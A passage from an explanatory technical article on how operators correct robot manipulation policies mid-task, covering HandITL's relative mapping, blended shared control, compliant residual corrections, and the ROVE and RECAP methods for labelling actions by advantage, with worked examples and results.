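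For the arms, HandITL uses the speed of the operator's hand. If $v$ is that speed, $g$ a gain and $\Delta t$ the length of a control step, the arm's target position is

$$p_{\text{target}}=p_{\text{policy}}+g\,v\,\Delta t .$$

With a gain of 1 and steps of 0.02 seconds, an operator's hand moving left at 50 mm/s shifts each target 1 mm to the left of where the policy would have put it. When the hand stops, a smoothing filter gradually reduces the shift to zero. Rotations work the same way. If the shift depended on the hand's position instead, an operator who stopped 5 cm from their starting point would keep pushing the arm off course until they returned to that point.

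HandITL has two modes. In *full takeover*, the operator's action replaces the policy's, which suits severe failures. In *copilot* mode, the policy keeps controlling the robot and the operator adds a small correction to the arm's movement. If the policy moves the arm 3 mm forward and the operator adds 1 mm to the left, the arm makes both movements. The operator doesn't have to reproduce the forward movement, as they would in a full takeover.

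### Does the robot keep hold of the object?

The first test examined only the switch from the policy to the operator. An operator made the robot grasp a drill or a bread clip by remote control, let the policy run, and then took over three times. Ten trials gave 30 takeovers per task for each method. The team compared HandITL with three alternatives: switching directly to the glove's pose, adding changes in joint angle as in the formula above ("delta commands"), and using a *Jacobian* mapping, which converts small fingertip movements into joint movements.

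Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or let go of the drill's trigger. With HandITL, the robot kept its grasp in nearly every takeover. In the one failure with the bread clip, the operator mishandled the clip after a successful switch.

The team also measured how much the command to the hand's joints changed at the moment of the switch. On the bread clip task, the average change was 0.0438 with direct switching, 0.00623 with delta commands and 0.000068 with HandITL, which gives the reported 99.8% reduction in jitter from direct switching. On the drill task, HandITL reduced the change from 0.0275 to 0.000265, or by 99.0%, about the same as the Jacobian mapping. Direct switching caused larger jumps with the bread clip than with the drill because the robot held the clip with a more open hand, which differed more from the operator's.

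A relative mapping starts from the robot's own pose, so a very small jump is almost guaranteed. Whether the operator can still work well afterwards is a harder question. In the second test, two operators each did two tasks five times with every method, and were in control from the start:

| Method | Parts: average time | Parts: interventions | Parts: retries | Drill: average time | Drill: trigger pressed |
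|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian mapping | 68.0 s | 31 | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| Delta commands | 56.7 s | 23 | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Direct teleoperation | 52.9 s | 21 | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
| HandITL | 42.8 s | 17 | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

The parts task involved picking up and placing small objects. Over ten trials per method, retries fell from eight to one, which is the reported 87.5% reduction in grasp failures. Average time fell by 19.1%, from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. Most of that reduction came from the second operator, whose average fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds, while the first operator's fell from 43.9 to 40.0.

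Li and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the quality of the grasps. Delta commands and the Jacobian mapping drifted during fast movements and left the fingers in awkward positions. But direct teleoperation kept the thumb opposite the fingers, as HandITL did, so grasp quality doesn't explain why HandITL beat it on the parts task.

HandITL saved about a second on the drill task, a small gain compared with the variation between trials. Operators twice failed to press the trigger. They sometimes needed a moment to adapt, because the relative mapping moves the fingers slightly differently from ordinary teleoperation and the gloves gave no sense of touch.

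### Training on an hour of corrections

For the last test, the team fine-tuned a VLA on 20 hours of demonstrations of three long tasks: taking an assembly apart with an electric drill, unscrewing one by hand, and the parts task. They then continued training it in four ways, producing four policies. One policy trained longer on the old demonstrations. The other three each trained on an additional hour of new demonstrations, runs with full takeovers, or runs in copilot mode. All three mixed the new data with the old demonstrations in the same proportion.

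Policies trained with HandITL data scored 19% higher on average than those trained on standard teleoperation data. New demonstrations gave small and inconsistent gains, and copilot data generally did best. The score measures how many parts of a task the robot completes, so a robot can score well without finishing it. Each policy had ten test runs.

An hour of intervention data also includes stretches in which the policy controls the robot alone, so the operator steers for less than an hour. The result supports collecting takeovers rather than extra demonstrations, as the leader-arm studies did, but it doesn't show how much a smooth switch improves the policy, because the team didn't train a policy on takeovers made by direct switching. If direct switching usually makes the robot drop the drill, though, operators could hardly use it to record useful corrections.

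### Asking the operator to match the robot first

Other teams keep the absolute mapping and have the operator match the robot's pose before taking control. In *DexPIE* (2026), the operator copies the robot's wrist orientation and hand shape, then presses a key. The operator may not have time for this if the robot is about to drop something.

In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the operator that time by moving the robot back to a pose from the last five seconds. A display shows the operator's pose next to the robot's. After the operator takes over, the software blends the old hand command into the operator's over two seconds. If the robot's finger is at 60° and the operator's at 20°, the command is 40° after one second and 20° after two. The blend prevents a jolt, but the hand still opens, so the operator can keep hold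 of the object only by matching the robot's pose before taking over.

The team keeps the absolute mapping so that a command means the same in demonstrations, corrections and the policy's output. They also point out that a mismatch between the operator's hand pose and the robot's spoils the data. The first recorded movements would be the operator adjusting to the robot's pose instead of fixing the mistake, and the policy would learn to copy them. During the two-second blend, they record the operator's live command, which differs from what the robot is doing, but only slightly if the poses already match.

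After 200 demonstrations per task and rounds of such corrections, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials of each of three tasks: picking up a marker, uncapping it and writing with it. A fourth task, passing the marker between the hands, also needed reinforcement learning. The team didn't use takeovers for a fifth task, turning the marker within one hand, because moving the robot back doesn't return the marker to where it was.

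In DexHiL, the arm-and-hand system mentioned in the discussion of Sirius, Han and colleagues combine both mappings. The arm moves relative to its pose at takeover, while the glove sets the finger angles directly. By the third round, people had spent 13 minutes recording takeovers, compared with 20 minutes for the same number of demonstrations. The robot succeeded four fewer times in 20 attempts with the tissue, and six fewer with the toy, when it was trained on those extra demonstrations instead of the takeovers.

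### What to record when two commands mix

In a full takeover, the operator's command and the robot's movement are nearly the same, so either can serve as the training label. Under shared control they differ. Operators may learn to exaggerate their commands, a concern HG-DAgger raises about a steering wheel that works only half the time. Exaggerated commands are too large to copy, so the arm's actual movement is the better label. But until the operator has adjusted, that movement still contains part of the policy's mistake, so neither label is right at every step.

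Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, train on the executed blend and vary the weights to limit this problem. The policy's share of control is

$$\alpha=f(S,M)\,f(C,M),\qquad f(w,M)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}}.$$

Here $S$ measures how closely the two commands agree in direction, $C$ is the policy's confidence, and $M$ is how hard the operator pushes, from 0 to 1. If the commands agree completely ($S=1$), confidence is 0.9 and the operator pushes gently ($M=0.2$), the policy has about 84% of the control. If the operator pushes as hard as possible, or in the direction opposite to the policy's command, the policy's share drops almost to zero. The software calculates the share separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths it over time.

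A fixed blend can't adapt this way, so it responds more slowly. With each side's share fixed at half, the robot took 1.15 seconds to come close to the operator's commanded direction and speed, compared with 0.20 seconds for the adaptive version and 0.15 seconds for an ordinary takeover.

After five rounds of corrections by two experienced operators, the robot trained with HandITL stowed a can in a cupboard in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger, and scooped almonds into a bag in 50%, compared with 15%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the differences are six and seven successes. Blending made the start and end of corrections 57% smoother, and the corrections stayed closer to movements already in the training data.

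The team also tested the choice of label on a simulated coffee task. These are the success rates after each round:

| Execution and training label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary takeover (HG-DAgger) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive blend, trained on the human's command | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Fixed half-and-half blend, trained on the blend | 3% | 13% | 15% |
| Adaptive blend, trained on the blend | 8% | 15% | 27% |

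The blended command that the robot executed was the better training label early on, but by the third round the gap was only four points, about as much as results varied between training runs. Shared control seems to have mattered more than which command the computer stored.

In a study with 14 novices using a SpaceMouse, blending shortened successful runs and reduced the number of steps in which people intervened. It was unclear from their workload ratings whether blending felt easier. Data from novices improved the policies less than data from the experienced operators. On the almond task, training on novices' corrections from ordinary takeovers reduced the robot's success to zero, while training on their blended corrections still helped. Perhaps the policy's share of each movement smoothed out the novices' mistakes.

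Shared control can also improve full demonstrations. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles, so that a person steers throughout and a program makes small adjustments. They trained the program in simulation with an imitation of the operator based on less than five minutes of real recordings. In tests with 16 people, the program raised novices' success rate at meshing gears and inserting pegs and helped experienced operators thread nuts faster. Policies trained on demonstrations recorded with this help also performed better.

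### Pushing the arm while the policy runs

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) store the correction separately to avoid mixing the labels. The operator holds a handle at the end of the robot arm and pushes whenever the movement needs adjusting. The policy keeps running throughout, so the operator can feel which way it is driving the arm. A key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends.

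The arm's controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 N/m, so a push of 5 N moves the arm about 5 mm from the policy's path. When the operator lets go, the arm returns to that path. The computer records the policy's command, the operator's 5 mm correction, called the *delta*, and the readings of a force sensor. A small second policy then learns to predict the delta, while the base policy stays unchanged.

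The second policy also predicts how hard the robot should press. A recorded position isn't enough when part of the force came from a person's hand, as with the hand-sanitiser pump described earlier. This policy runs 50 times a second, so it can react to contact faster than the base policy, which makes a new plan only once a second.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on standing books up on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. The base policies had trained on 150 demonstrations per task. After 50 episodes of corrections, the success rates over 20 trials were:

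| Policy | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 20% |
| With additions learned from full takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| With additions learned from pushes on the handle | 100% | 70% |

The takeovers used the same handle, with the policy switched off and the spring's stiffness set to zero, so the comparison doesn't depend on the device. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling back from a book too early. Xu and colleagues blame the abrupt change of control. People also need a short time to settle after a takeover, a problem that ROVE addresses. Force mattered about as much as smoothness. The best policy that didn't use force was 45 points worse on the books and 20 points worse on the belt.

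The headline figure for each task comes from the better of two versions of the second policy. Only one version received the base policy's action as input. That input raised success on the books from 75% to 100% but lowered it on the belt from 70% to 25%, barely above the base policy's rate. Anyone using the method on a new task would have to try both versions.

Success was highest when training drew more samples from the moments just after a correction began. It fell when training also drew more from the moments just before, which supports discarding them, as Sirius does. Updating the second policy after every few episodes, instead of once at the end, made training unstable, and the final policy failed the book task every time. In the IWR study's coffee task, however, several rounds worked better than one. Xu and colleagues also recommend starting only once the base policy succeeds in at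 least 10% to 20% of attempts.

A handle moves only the arm, so the operator can't use it to correct a finger that has slipped off a drill's trigger. The operator also has to stand within reach of the robot. HandITL's copilot mode lets the operator add similar small corrections from a distance, but the operator can't feel the robot's movement.

Engineers can also calculate additions from ordinary takeovers by subtracting the policy's action from the operator's, but the result includes the operator's slowness. Suppose the policy would move 5 mm per step and a careful operator moves 1 mm. Training on the difference would teach the robot to slow down by 4 mm per step, even if its direction was right. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes using the point 5 mm along the operator's path as the target instead, so that the robot learns where the operator went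 but keeps its own speed.

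## ROVE: hesitant takeovers of a humanoid robot

HandITL prevents a jolt when control switches, but the operator still takes over a robot that is close to failing, in a pose the operator did not choose. On a humanoid, the operator also has to take over the head, waist, arms and hands all at once. *ROVE*, a June 2026 paper by XPENG Robotics (part of a Chinese carmaker) and three universities, describes how people behave in the first moments of such a takeover and what happens to a policy that copies them. The learning method the team developed in response is also called ROVE.

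### Two people for one takeover

The team used one of XPENG's IRON humanoids. Its policy is a VLA that sets 50 values for the body joints and hands. A takeover needs two people, a supervisor and an operator. The supervisor watches the robot and pauses the policy when a failure seems likely. The operator, who wears motion-capture equipment and sees the robot's situation through a virtual-reality headset, then copies the pose of the robot's body and hands as closely as possible. The supervisor switches control to the operator, and a filter smooths out the remaining differences so that the robot doesn't jump to a new pose. The operator finishes the task rather than returning control once the robot has recovered.

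The pause gives the operator time to prepare, but only if the robot isn't about to drop something. The arrangement also requires two people for one robot. The team cuts the pause out of the recordings, so its intervention rates probably leave out the time operators spend matching the pose.

In runs with a takeover, the operator controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time when the task was erasing a whiteboard and 4.5% when it was putting bread in a toaster. These figures are a poor guide to which task needed more help, because operators on the toaster task mostly waited until the robot had tried three to five times to line up the bread with the slot. Those failed attempts added to the time under the policy's control, which lowered the operator's share.

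### The adaptation stage

ROVE divides each run with a takeover into three stages. During the *autonomous rollout*, the policy controls the robot. The *adaptation* stage begins when the operator gains control and lasts until they start to make steady progress. The *recovery* stage covers the rest of the task.

Even highly skilled operators often move hesitantly while adapting to the robot. They may pull its hand back, keep fumbling from the position in which the policy was failing, or need a while to get used to its pose. The team says this is because operators can't feel what the robot is touching, its joint limits differ from a person's, and the software translates human movements imperfectly. Matching the pose beforehand doesn't remove these problems, because operators can learn how the robot responds only by moving it.

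Suppose a slice of bread is resting crookedly on the edge of the slot. The operator takes over, draws the hand back, hovers for two seconds and nudges the bread the wrong way, then lifts it clear and inserts it. Only the last two movements are worth copying. But the image of the crooked bread comes at the start of the takeover, so a policy that copies the whole takeover learns to draw back and hover when the bread is crooked, which is when it most needs the right action.

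### When copying corrections makes a robot worse

In the whiteboard task, the robot had to pick up an eraser and wipe off a handwritten mark. The team drew 20 marks across the board and ran one trial for each. In the toaster task, the robot had to take a slice of bread from a container and push it fully into a slot. The team ran 30 trials of each policy on this task. The base policies had trained on 225 demonstrations for the whiteboard and 220 for the toaster.

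The team compared ROVE with three other ways of learning from the robot's runs and the operator's takeovers, using the same robot and VLA throughout. HG-DAgger copied all of the operator's actions, including those from the adaptation stage. Filtered cloning copied only the parts of each run that ROVE's critic scored above a threshold. The third method was RECAP, which ROVE builds on.

According to the paper, the robot performed worse than the base policy on both tasks after retraining with HG-DAgger, although the *ROVE* project page mentions a decline on only one. The retrained robot also tended to hesitate. ROVE had the highest average success rate over the two tasks, ahead of filtered cloning and RECAP.

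The robot's hesitation suggests that it had picked up the operators' habits, but there may have been other causes. In *FailPoint-X*, training on recoveries made a policy worse at the ordinary task. The PHIL team found that late takeovers taught robots to back away when nothing was wrong, and the toaster takeovers were late. Training HG-DAgger on the same takeovers without the adaptation stage would help separate these explanations, but the ROVE team did not include that comparison.

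IWR and Sirius would probably have had the same problem, since both give corrections extra weight without checking how good they are. But policies that copied corrections made with leader arms did well in the studies described earlier. Copying corrections may therefore do the most harm on robots that are hard to steer.

Full demonstrations on a humanoid also seem to vary in quality. With only demonstrations as training data, ROVE did better than ordinary imitation on both tasks. Extra demonstrations also improved the imitation policy, but policies trained only on demonstrations rarely tried again after a failure. The robot trained with ROVE backed off and tried again when the bread missed the slot.

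### RECAP: labelling actions as good or bad

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, introduced RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". An *advantage* measures how much better a stretch of actions turned out than the critic predicted.

RECAP's critic estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete. Each step costs 1 and a failed run costs a large additional amount, so a robot that needs 60 more steps to succeed has a value of −60. For a stretch of $N$ actions, the advantage is

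$$A=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t).$$

If the critic predicts 60 more steps, and 16 steps later predicts only 34, the advantage is $-16-34+60=10$, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction.

If the advantage is above a threshold, the computer adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's written instruction. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy then learns to imitate all of the data, good and bad, with these labels. When the robot is working, the policy always gets the positive label, which steers it toward the kind of action that went well. Failed actions can therefore stay in the training data.

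Corrections are an exception, because RECAP labels them positive regardless of the critic's estimate. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they don't claim that experts do. They say that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts can't provide corrections of consistent quality or improve subtle things such as the robot's overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find alone, and let it learn the finer details from its own practice.

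### What RECAP achieved, with and without takeovers

RECAP's robot had two arms with simple grippers, which are easier to take over than a humanoid's hands. Its policy, π\*0.6, is a VLA already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The robot had to make a double espresso on a professional machine within 200 seconds, fold a button-up shirt within 500 seconds, and assemble, label and stack a cardboard box within 600 seconds. It also had a simpler laundry task with T-shirts and shorts.

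Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of espressos and shirts it completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on those tasks. Its final success rate was above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. In a longer run, it made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from takeovers. The box task used 600 unassisted runs and 360 runs with takeovers in each of two rounds. Boxes per hour fell after the first round but ended at twice the starting level. For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no corrections, and output still rose by 50% over two rounds. In another test, the robot had to learn not to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing down. It reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 runs each, again without takeovers. The results are therefore strong evidence for letting a robot learn from its own practice, but weak evidence about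 the value of the operator's corrections.

### Counting hesitation as part of the failure

ROVE keeps RECAP's positive and negative labels but uses the critic to evaluate the operator's actions along with all the others. It gives the positive label to the 30% of stretches with the highest advantages, whoever was in control. Q-OIL instead deals with imperfect corrections by giving the operator's actions a small bonus.

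This makes the critic's accuracy more important, and runs with takeovers can easily mislead it. The operator always carries on until the task is complete, so every such run ends in success, even though the policy was failing. ROVE therefore adds a penalty partway through the run:

$$
r_t=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{when the task succeeds,}\\
-500 & \text{when the robot fails by itself, or when adaptation ends,}\\
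-1 & \text{at every other step.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose adaptation lasts 40 steps and recovery another 60. With the penalty at the end of adaptation, the total reward from the moment of takeover is about −600. If the penalty came at the start of the takeover, the rewards after it would total only about −100, the same as for a robot smoothly completing the last 100 steps of the task. The critic would then learn to assign a high value to states where the hand hovers uncertainly over the toaster. Placing the penalty later groups the hesitation with the policy's failure, so the critic learns to assign a high value only to the recovery.

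Where exactly adaptation ends is a matter of judgement. ROVE argues that placing the boundary slightly too late is safer than placing it too early. A late boundary wastes a few good actions, while an early one counts hesitant movements as recovery.

The team tested the timing on the whiteboard task. Success was 80% with the standard settings, in which the critic looks 16 steps ahead. It fell to 65% when the critic looked 50 steps ahead, and to 50% when the team also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover. Half of the 30-point loss that *ROVE* lists for the last result came from looking further ahead. Moving the penalty accounts for the other 15 points, a difference of three trials out of 20 that could be chance. The argument for a late boundary is sensible, but this test gives it limited support.

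### An optimistic critic

RECAP's critic learns the average outcome of all recorded runs that passed through a similar situation. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on another method for training VLAs on mixed data, criticises earlier progress-based estimates for reflecting average quality in this way. If many of the runs contain clumsy takeovers, the average is low, and a mediocre recovery can look like an improvement.

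ROVE trains its critic to lean towards the better outcomes. The training target $\hat V$ is the reward over the next 16 steps plus the critic's estimate for the situation the robot has reached by then. Ordinary training would penalise errors in both directions equally. ROVE uses an *expectile loss*, which penalises them unequally:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}
0.7\,(\hat V-V)^2 & \text{if the outcome was better than estimated } (\hat V\ge V),\\
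0.3\,(\hat V-V)^2 & \text{if it was worse } (\hat V<V).
\end{cases}
$$

Take the bread on the edge of the slot again. Suppose that half of the recorded runs need 40 more steps from there, and the other half, with a lot of fumbling, need 140. The average value is −90. With the expectile loss, the best estimate is the point where the two pulls balance:

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.7\,(-40-V)&=0.3\,(V+140),\\
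V&=-70.
\end{aligned}
$$

If the operator spends 16 steps on a mediocre manoeuvre that leaves the robot 60 steps from success, the total is 76. That is 14 fewer than the average of 90, so the manoeuvre may earn a positive label when judged against the average, but it is 6 more than the optimistic estimate of 70. Using the optimistic estimate therefore gives the policy a better chance of learning from quick recoveries rather than passable ones.

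The optimism affects the labels because it raises estimates most where outcomes vary most, which is probably just after a takeover. Raising every estimate by the same amount would have no effect, since the labels depend on how the advantages rank. But outcomes also vary through luck. If bread dropped at an angle sometimes happens to slide into the slot, an optimistic critic will overrate that position. Raising the 0.7 towards 1 would increase both the benefit and the risk.

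The expectile loss comes from Implicit Q-Learning, the method that did poorly on Sirius's data. Implicit Q-Learning also has to learn a value for each action. ROVE's critic uses only the camera image and the instruction, so it can learn from videos of people, which contain no robot actions. The team recorded 180 videos per task with a head-mounted camera, half showing successes and half failures.

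On a recording that the team kept out of training, a critic trained without the videos overrated a half-erased whiteboard, while one trained with them followed the real progress more closely. In a similar comparison, the optimistic critic marked a failed wipe more clearly than an averaging critic did. These examples show that the estimates improved, but they don't measure how many more tasks the robot completed as a result.

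ROVE also uses the negative label while the robot is working. The policy calculates its movement under both labels, and the robot follows

$$v=v_{\text{neg}}+\beta\,(v_{\text{pos}}-v_{\text{neg}}).$$

If the policy moves the robot 1 mm to the right under the negative label and 3 mm under the positive label, then $\beta=1$ gives 3 mm. With $\beta=1.5$, the robot moves 4 mm, further from what the policy associates with poor results. Filtered cloning can't do this because it discards the poor actions. This may be one reason it did worse than ROVE, even though both used the same critic.

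The comparison with RECAP is less clear-cut. The ROVE team gave its version of RECAP the same rewards as ROVE, including the penalty after adaptation, and automatically labelled corrections as positive only after adaptation ended. The original RECAP would also have labelled the operator's hesitation as positive. ROVE's advantage over the modified version must therefore come from other differences, such as its optimistic critic and its ability to label parts of a recovery as negative.

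### Three rounds on two tasks

The team ran ROVE for three rounds. In each round, they collected new runs and takeovers with the latest policy, then updated the critic and the policy. This added 232 runs for the whiteboard task and 270 for the toaster task, slightly more than the number of demonstrations used to train each base policy. Success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard (9 to 16 of 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster (17 to 26 of 30). Gains this large on both tasks are unlikely to be due to luck in the test trials, but they combine the effects of the learning method and the additional data. Another method might also have improved over three rounds.

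Both tasks also used only one model of robot, which did not have to walk. Walking would make takeovers harder, since an operator who hesitates while the robot is off balance could make it fall. The robot had no wrist cameras or touch sensors, which limited its precision. The *ROVE* project page shows it installing a screw, which requires millimetre accuracy, but gives no success rate.
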